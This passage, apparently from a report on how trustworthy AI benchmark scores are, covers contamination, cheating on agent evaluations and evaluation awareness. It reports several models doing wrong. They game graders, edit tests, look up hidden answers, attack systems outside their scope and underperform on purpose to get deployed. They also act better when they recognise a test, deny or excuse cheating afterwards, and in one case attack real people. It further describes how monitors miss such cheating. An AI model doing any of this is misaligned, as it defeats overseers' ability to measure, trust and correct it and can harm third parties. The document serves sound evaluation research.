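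Benchmark writers can help detect leaks by putting a canary string, a unique random code, in every file. Developers can delete any document that contains the code, and a model that can output the code was probably trained on one of those documents. But the code doesn't help when someone copies the questions without it, or when a developer doesn't filter. A model's ability to output the code also doesn't prove that it was trained on the answers, since the code may appear on pages that only discuss the benchmark.

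### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because the fixes for its tasks are online, along with release notes and discussions. OpenAI noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of these Django tasks require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the version of Django that may have introduced it.

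For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could vary the instructions, the questions and the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

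All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes:

| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of the issue's title | The condition that the patch added, including a password check |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and a short description | The file, the function and a code comment from the patch, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID only | Details of the task description and the patch, with exact line numbers |

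The Gemini example is the most convincing, because an ID contains almost no information about the fix. GPT-5.2 got a hint that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, so a good programmer could have guessed most of that patch, though not the password check. Guessing can explain a lot of apparent recall. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, a 2025 study found that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% for files outside it.

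*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a follow-up in which human experts take GPT-5's place. They split each issue into pieces and reveal them one at a time, from broad to specific. After each round, they check whether the model has produced any task-specific details that weren't in the prompt, which shows how much help it needed.

### From recall to points

OpenAI gave no count of the tasks that each model could recall, but even a full count wouldn't show how much the score had risen. The gain is

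gain = share of tasks seen in training × (pass rate on them after exposure − pass rate on them without exposure)

Suppose a model has seen 100 of the 500 tasks and passes 90 of those. If it would have passed 80 of them anyway, exposure added 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points, to its overall pass rate. If it would have passed only 30, exposure added 12 points. A probe can help estimate how many tasks the model has seen, but not how many of those it would have passed anyway, because nobody has a copy of the same model that never saw them.

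A model's recall under questioning also differs from its recall during a test. One model may produce a memorized patch only after several hints, and never use it when given the ordinary prompt. Another may be unable to quote the patch but still recall which file to change, which makes a long search unnecessary.

### Fresh questions

One way to estimate the gain is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their benchmark, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models.

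The comparison depends on how closely the new problems match those in GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues asked for the same mix of solution lengths and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. This avoids the main objection to GSM-Symbolic, which is that its numbers were larger than the originals. Annotators asked to find the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

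The largest drop on the new problems was 8%, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on them than on GSM8K. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had real ability even though exposure had inflated its score.

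Another approach uses a model's training cut-off, the date its training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected programming problems from contest websites and recorded when each one came out. If a model does much better on problems from before its cut-off than on later ones, it may have seen the earlier problems.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode and almost none of those from September. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop, which suggests that harder contests were not the cause. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly stable. A model can therefore have seen more of a benchmark's problems from one source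 than from another.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) notes that SWE-bench's developers found no link between a task's difficulty and its date. But the models they tested in 2023 solved very few tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a link.

### Measurements on newer models

GSM1k and LiveCodeBench's first results are from 2024, and leading models have since become much stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* estimates how much recent base models' scores depend on leaked items by marking every such item wrong, whether or not the model could have solved it unaided. These are the averages across 20 benchmarks:

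| Base model | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

ERNIE falls 16.6 points, from first place to last. That drop is the most that the leaks the researchers detected could have added to its score, not a measurement of what they did add. Its GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but a current model would surely solve many of those primary-school problems without having seen them. Leaks that the researchers missed could have added more.

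*BenchChecker* (2026) removes contaminated cases from bug-fixing benchmarks. Among the ten best entries on each leaderboard, scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These are relative drops, so an 11.8% drop would lower a score of 75% to about 66%. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average drop was about 20% for easy bugs and 40% for medium ones. *BenchChecker* interprets this as a sign that models rely more on memory when a bug is harder. The remaining cases may also be harder for other reasons, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

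Changing the tasks is another way to estimate how much prior exposure raised a score. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with GSM-Symbolic, part of each drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. A model that had never seen DeepSWE would make a good control, since any drop in its score would have to come from the changes themselves.

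The evidence about Kimi-K3.1-Pro is more direct. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 have hidden tests that check rules the agent never receives. One asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A musician might guess the usual ranges, so this example is weak by itself, but other tasks showed the same pattern. A model grader found hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. Schaeffer and Räuker reported earlier that Kimi-K3.1-Pro kept applying such a rule even after they had edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a good guess.

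Some new benchmarks show no obvious sign of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful changes with the original developers' changes and found low similarity. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures of similarity. The agents were evidently not reproducing the developers' code from memory, although they could still have remembered the general approach.

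### When exposure fades

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't prove that the finished model remembers it. Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text that included questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and held out 10,000 other questions for comparison. At first they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the amount the influential Chinchilla study recommended. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on the held-out questions, 65% on questions that appeared four times in its training data and 96% on those that appeared 144 times.

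The effect shrank as training continued on fresh text. When a model with 124 million parameters trained on 15 times the recommended amount of text, 12 copies of a question made no detectable difference. If all the exposure came early, later training on five times the recommended amount could erase the effect of even 144 copies. Bordt and colleagues then showed a partly trained OLMo-7B, a larger open model, benchmark questions four times, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

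Test questions may need to be repeated many more times in the training data to raise scores when a model has to write out its answers in full. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 344 million parameters on copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. Up to ten copies had almost no effect, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped. With multiple-choice questions, four copies of each raised the score of Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model by 11 points. That model only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others, whereas a model reciting a solution can go wrong at any of hundreds of tokens.

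The models trained on copies of MATH had memorized the test instead of learning to solve its problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the score of a heavily contaminated model by a factor of up to 40. Fresh training data weakened the effect here too.

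These results show that a few copies of a test early in training may do little to inflate a score, but they don't rule out inflated scores in commercial models. Larger models remember more. Bordt and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model gained 5 points from four copies of each question, while their 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 20 after training on the same amount of text. A model that sees the questions late in training also has little time to forget them, and ERNIE's recitations show that a finished base model can retain almost an entire test.

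### Keeping the test unseen

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. It rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. Benchmarks kept private to prevent leaks had similar ratings to public ones, and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated than newer ones.

This is weak evidence about private sets, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The study also measured how close the top scores were at one moment, not how fast they had converged. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap:

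saturation = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²)

To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. If the best model scores 92% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, the saturation index is 0.84, which counts as high. Using all 400 questions gives 0.03, which counts as low. In any case, keeping a test private protects the meaning of its scores, but the test can still saturate as models get better at the task.

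Each of the common defences leaves a gap:

| Defence | What it prevents | Gap or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on published files | Outsiders can't check the questions or answers |
| Rolling questions, newer than the model's cut-off | Training on the exact questions | Few questions for the newest models, and constant work to add more |
| Generated variants | Repeating a memorised answer | Training on other variants still helps, and some may be harder than the originals |
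| Encrypted or password-protected answers | Accidental copying by web crawlers | One unprotected copy is enough to defeat it |

A wrong answer in a private test's key may go unnoticed for years, whereas outsiders could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. A private test also doesn't stay completely private, since testing a hosted model means sending the questions to its developer. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues kept the GSM1k problems private at first, promised to publish them by June 2025, and held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

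Rolling sets have fewer usable problems for newer models. To avoid problems that DeepSeek's models might have seen, Jain and colleagues had to cut their set from 511 problems to 349. A rolling set that is no longer updated becomes a fixed test. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training agents, still used a version of LiveCodeBench whose newest problems date from April 2025. Experts can also write new tasks, as they did for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) in codebases they knew well. This avoids reusing published fixes but takes a lot of skilled work.

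Repairing an old benchmark doesn't undo models' memorization of its questions. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol for SWE-Bench Pro V2 stops agents from looking up fixes during a run, but not from using fixes memorized in training.

Developers have begun to mention memorisation when they launch models. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic said in a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. These notes are useful warnings, but readers can't use them to correct a score. Ganhotra recommends publishing a second score on any cleaner subset, which would at least show whether a model's lead depends on the suspect problems.

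The same launches also included private tests. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and no details of how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Such a test may well be free of contamination, but buyers can't check that or anything else about it themselves.

The shop is in a better position because it can inspect its own private test. Its engineers should keep the 200 cases out of public code repositories. They also shouldn't use any of them as worked examples in the prompt, which would give the model the answers without any training. Each month they can replace some of the cases with new customer messages, though they would have to write grading rules for them.

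## Did the model do the task, or only satisfy the test?

A model may be able to pass a test without doing the work, even if no model has trained on that test. Suppose the shop gives an agent a queue of 50 refund requests, and the grader checks only that the queue is empty afterwards. The agent could close all 50 without paying anyone, and the harness would record a pass. If the grader instead compared each decision with a list of correct ones, and the engineers had left that list in a folder the agent could open, the agent could pass by copying the list.

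Closing the requests is gaming the grader, which means meeting the grading rule without doing the task the rule was meant to check. Copying the list is looking up the answer during the run. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, draws this distinction and treats both as cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it was implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. Unlike contamination through training, looking up an answer can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

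Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the model broke a stated rule or knew it was cheating. NIST's *Background* explains that a measurement loses its validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair. If two agents can each handle 40 of the 50 refund requests properly, an agent that simply closes the other ten passes because the queue is empty, while one that leaves them for a person fails.

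Gaming raises *f*, the term in the grading-error formula for the chance that a wrong answer passes. A weak test passes code with mistakes it doesn't check for, and an agent that can run code and read files may search for those gaps.

Sometimes the people who built the harness are at fault. The 2026 Meerkat audit, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found harnesses that passed answers to the model. A model can score highly in such a harness without breaking any rule, and someone who read only its final answers wouldn't notice.

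### How often cheating succeeds

In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its earlier agent evaluations for cheating, and people checked every successful case it found. These are the shares of logs in which cheating produced a pass:

| Benchmark | Looking up the answer | Gaming the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 0.3% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
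| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software vulnerabilities) | – | 4.8% |

The rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They also average over models that behaved differently. For SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had logs of five models that each attempted 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks by looking up the fix, and o4-mini passed five by gaming the tests. Those five passes are 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's. Gaming therefore raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point and, as far as CAISI could tell, did not raise the other models' scores.

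The 4.8% probably reflects the tasks more than the models. CAISI's CVE-Bench results covered only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few. In each case, the agent was supposed to exploit a particular server vulnerability but found another way to produce the effect the grader checked for. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes several such loopholes.

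Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the secret answer to at least one of its 40 puzzles, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, but this had no effect because the harness restores the original tests before grading. The low success rates are therefore partly due to well-built harnesses, and the same models could cheat more successfully in a poorly built one.

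### Three time horizons for one model

A few cheating runs among thousands barely change a pass rate, but frequent cheating on the hardest tasks can make the result uninterpretable. METR, which independently tests AI systems, found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall steadily each time the length doubles:

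ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon and *β* measures how steeply the odds fall.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, for example, the model obtained hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated what would happen if it counted them as successes or dropped them:

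| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how one set of runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks. On 32-hour tasks, it passes 25% honestly, fails 30% and cheats on 45%. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the pass rate on the long tasks is 25%, and the curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If the tester drops the cheating runs, the rate is 25/55, or 45%, and the crossing moves to 25 hours. If the tester counts cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the curve doesn't reach 50% until about 840 hours, far beyond any task in the test. A small change in the pass rate then moves the crossing a long way. At 68% instead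 of 70%, it would be at about 380 hours.

None of the three treatments shows how the model would have done on those tasks if it had kept to the rules, which is what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have solved none of them, but a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the work. That treatment is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how often the model finishes a job in the permitted way. However, it doesn't give a guaranteed minimum for the model's ability, because any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success.

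Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because finding an answer isn't evidence of being able to work it out. Dropping the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on the remaining runs of similar length. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones. Dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

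METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, rather than on the test. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

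### Attempted cheating in the UK's cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models try to cheat, whether or not they succeed. In its tests, a model has to find a secret string hidden in a simulated computer system. The tests involve hacking, but each has a defined scope and rules, and AISI counted any action outside them as cheating. A language model monitored the tested model's actions and reasoning in each run.

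All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI regards the rates as lower bounds, since the monitor could miss cases.

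More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI concludes that training, including alignment training, substantially shapes this behaviour. However, five models are too few to rule out a modest link between capability and cheating. The differences between OpenAI's models are also too small to interpret. GPT-5.4's rate, 67 of 475 runs, has a Wilson interval of 11.3% to 17.5%, which includes the rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

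These rates aren't comparable to CAISI's, because AISI counted attempts that broke the rules, while CAISI's table counts only passes that cheating produced. A cheating attempt that fails doesn't raise the pass rate. AISI also reviews the transcripts for its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, no model has succeeded by cheating in those results without being caught. That is reassuring about AISI's scores, but it depends on the reviewers recognising every method of cheating a model might use.

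Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated was not reliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI points out that they may have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed, in which case even an honest model would give the wrong answer to "Did you cheat?"

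Reading the model's written reasoning had a different weakness, which was that the reasoning was often missing or showed no sign of the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and in 87% of its cheating cases there was no reasoning to read, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead anyway, and a monitor that read the reasoning could catch those runs.

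One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Tests that no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately includes hundreds of impossible tasks like the one AISI created by accident. They are coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench whose tests a language model altered to contradict the instructions. In one task, the correct count for a set of numbers is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agents were instructed to follow the written description over the tests, so the pass rate on the altered tasks measures how often they cheat, and the ideal score is 0%.

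Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result, so the tests visibly contradict each other. To check the altered SWE-bench tasks, they ran the original developers' fix and an empty patch on each, and discarded any version that either could pass. This left 349 tasks, each in both versions.

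GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single short program. The stronger of the eight models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. This fits AISI's view that training matters as well as capability.

CAISI found no successful gaming by GPT-5 in 498 ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks, so its 76% rate on ImpossibleBench doesn't mean that 76% of its ordinary passes are false. The ordinary tasks have honest solutions, and the agent can't normally see the tests that grade it. In ImpossibleBench, the agent could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. The benchmark is useful for measuring what a model does when it can pass only by cheating, but it doesn't measure how often that situation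 occurs.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the loosest, which asked for code that followed the description and passed all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The rate was also above 85% with a prompt that left out the request to pass the tests, so that request alone doesn't explain the cheating. The strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, cut GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. None of the four prompts made a significant difference to scores on the original tasks.

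On the harder SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt helped much less. GPT-5's rate was 66% with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one. Other changes to the set-up worked better:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls almost to zero | Lower pass rate on the original tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Stops the agent from editing them | Other methods still work |
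| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Average falls from 38% to 33% | Average pass rate on the original tasks falls from 83% to 80% |

The third change suggests that some of the cheating happened because there was no acceptable way to give up. A shop whose agent has to close every refund request could let it hand requests to staff, and count a handoff as a pass when it is justified.

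A model can pass an impossible task only by breaking the instructions, so Zhong and colleagues could also test how well a monitor detects cheating. They gave the transcripts to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One agent kept an outdated behaviour it had been told to fix, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

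Detection rates like these show how far a lower bound can fall below the true count. If a monitor catches 60% of gamed passes and raises no false alarms, 12 flagged passes in a suite imply about 20 gamed ones. But nobody knows whether the 60% rate holds for another suite, because the gamed passes that the monitor misses there are unlabeled.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

In a coding task, a model that knows it is being tested may still have to write working code. Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable to a model that recognises them. For example, if a shop tests whether its AI agent will admit a mistake to a customer, the agent can admit it in the test and behave differently with real customers. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

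*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can distinguish tests from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was meant to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8. The study used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use.

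They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

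Asking a model about tests may make it suspect one. If the question raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, because the order of the transcripts stays the same. But the AUROC doesn't correct for the effect if the question raises suspicion more for some real conversations than for others.

Other choices can distort the comparison between models. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts from real use, which model had produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, so a collection with many of them would make recognition look easier. Using one fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models.

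These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice on its own. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they couldn't check.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it does so. By this measure, recognition has become very common in some tests. The UK's AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

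The 96% figure shows only that the model considered whether it was being tested, not that it concluded it was or acted differently as a result. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real tasks. If the model asked itself the same question in 90% of those, its suspicion would be little evidence that it can tell tests from real use. A rate of 2% would mean it was separating them almost perfectly.

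Anthropic has tried to assess how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse.

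### Does recognition change behaviour?

Answering this question takes an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes whether the model believes it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. The change was clear but partial, perhaps because deleting the visible remarks doesn't remove everything that led the model to make them.

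A simpler experiment is to tell the model. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a test environment built to tempt a model into cheating. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
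|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model carried on almost as before, while the newer one mostly stopped. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and that the two differed mainly in how they behaved in recognisable honeypots. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, so honeypots alone would make Fable 5.2 look far more honest. But when peralice gave it an ordinary benchmark task with a known flaw in the grading, it exploited the flaw. The work took only a couple of days, and the table covers a single environment, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

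If such an effect is real, it changes what a behavioural pass rate measures. Let *a* be the share of cases that the model recognises as tests, *c*₁ its pass rate when it recognises them and *c*₀ its pass rate when it doesn't. The suite reports

*r* = *a* · *c*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *c*₀

Suppose the shop's agent recognises 80% of the honesty cases as tests, and is honest in 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Its pass rate on the suite is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 90%. But the agent takes customers for real, so they would get honest answers 70% of the time. The shop can't estimate that 70% (*c*₀) from only the cases where the agent didn't mention a test, because the agent may have recognised some of them silently, and the ones that look real may also be harder. Running the same case with and without a cue that it is a test gives better evidence.

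*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who altered a model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests and brought its behaviour closer to how it behaves in real use. Outside testers usually can't do this with a commercial model because they can't access its internal activity.

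A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark. The model mentioned being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen, named Apollo in its reasoning, and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions, and it deliberately underperformed on some tests so that Meta would deploy it. In an ability test, such underperformance makes the pass rate too low.

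An incident at AISI in July 2026 is a reason to be careful about dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the ground that the model knew nothing was real. During a cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

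Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test, because a model that behaves well only in tests would also pass.

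## Do models that pass the tests do useful work?

A suite's pass rate may poorly predict how a model will perform in use, even if the grader is accurate, the questions are new, and the model did every task honestly. Testing this requires comparing the pass rate with an outcome that matters, on the same or similar work.

One way to check is to have people judge each output that the suite has tested. Comparing their judgments with the test results shows how far the pass rate overstates or understates the share of useful outputs. The shop, for example, could ask its customer-service staff which of the 170 passing replies they would send unchanged. Another way is to run several models on the suite and see whether those with higher scores also do better in use.

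### What maintainers thought of passing patches

SWE-bench Verified passes a patch if the project's tests pass. In a real open-source project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the main code. In March 2026 METR published a comparison of the benchmark's verdicts with those of maintainers. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models' pass rates on the 95 were close to their rates on all 500.

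The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which maintainers normally expect with a patch, so the review was lenient in that respect.

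Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, and they found valid ones for only 1 of the 27 issues. But METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found dozens of tasks whose tests reject working code, so the assumption may make the maintainers' acceptance rate a little too low.

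### Adjusting for strict reviewers

A maintainer who requests changes to a model's patch might have done the same to a good patch by a colleague. To measure this, METR included 47 patches that people had written for the same set of tasks and that the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted rate = share of tasks on which maintainers accept the model's patch/0.68

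If maintainers accept a model's patch on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The benchmark's pass rate needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Across the five models, the pass rate averaged 34.9 percentage points above the unadjusted acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply an average pass rate of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23% before adjustment and 33% after.

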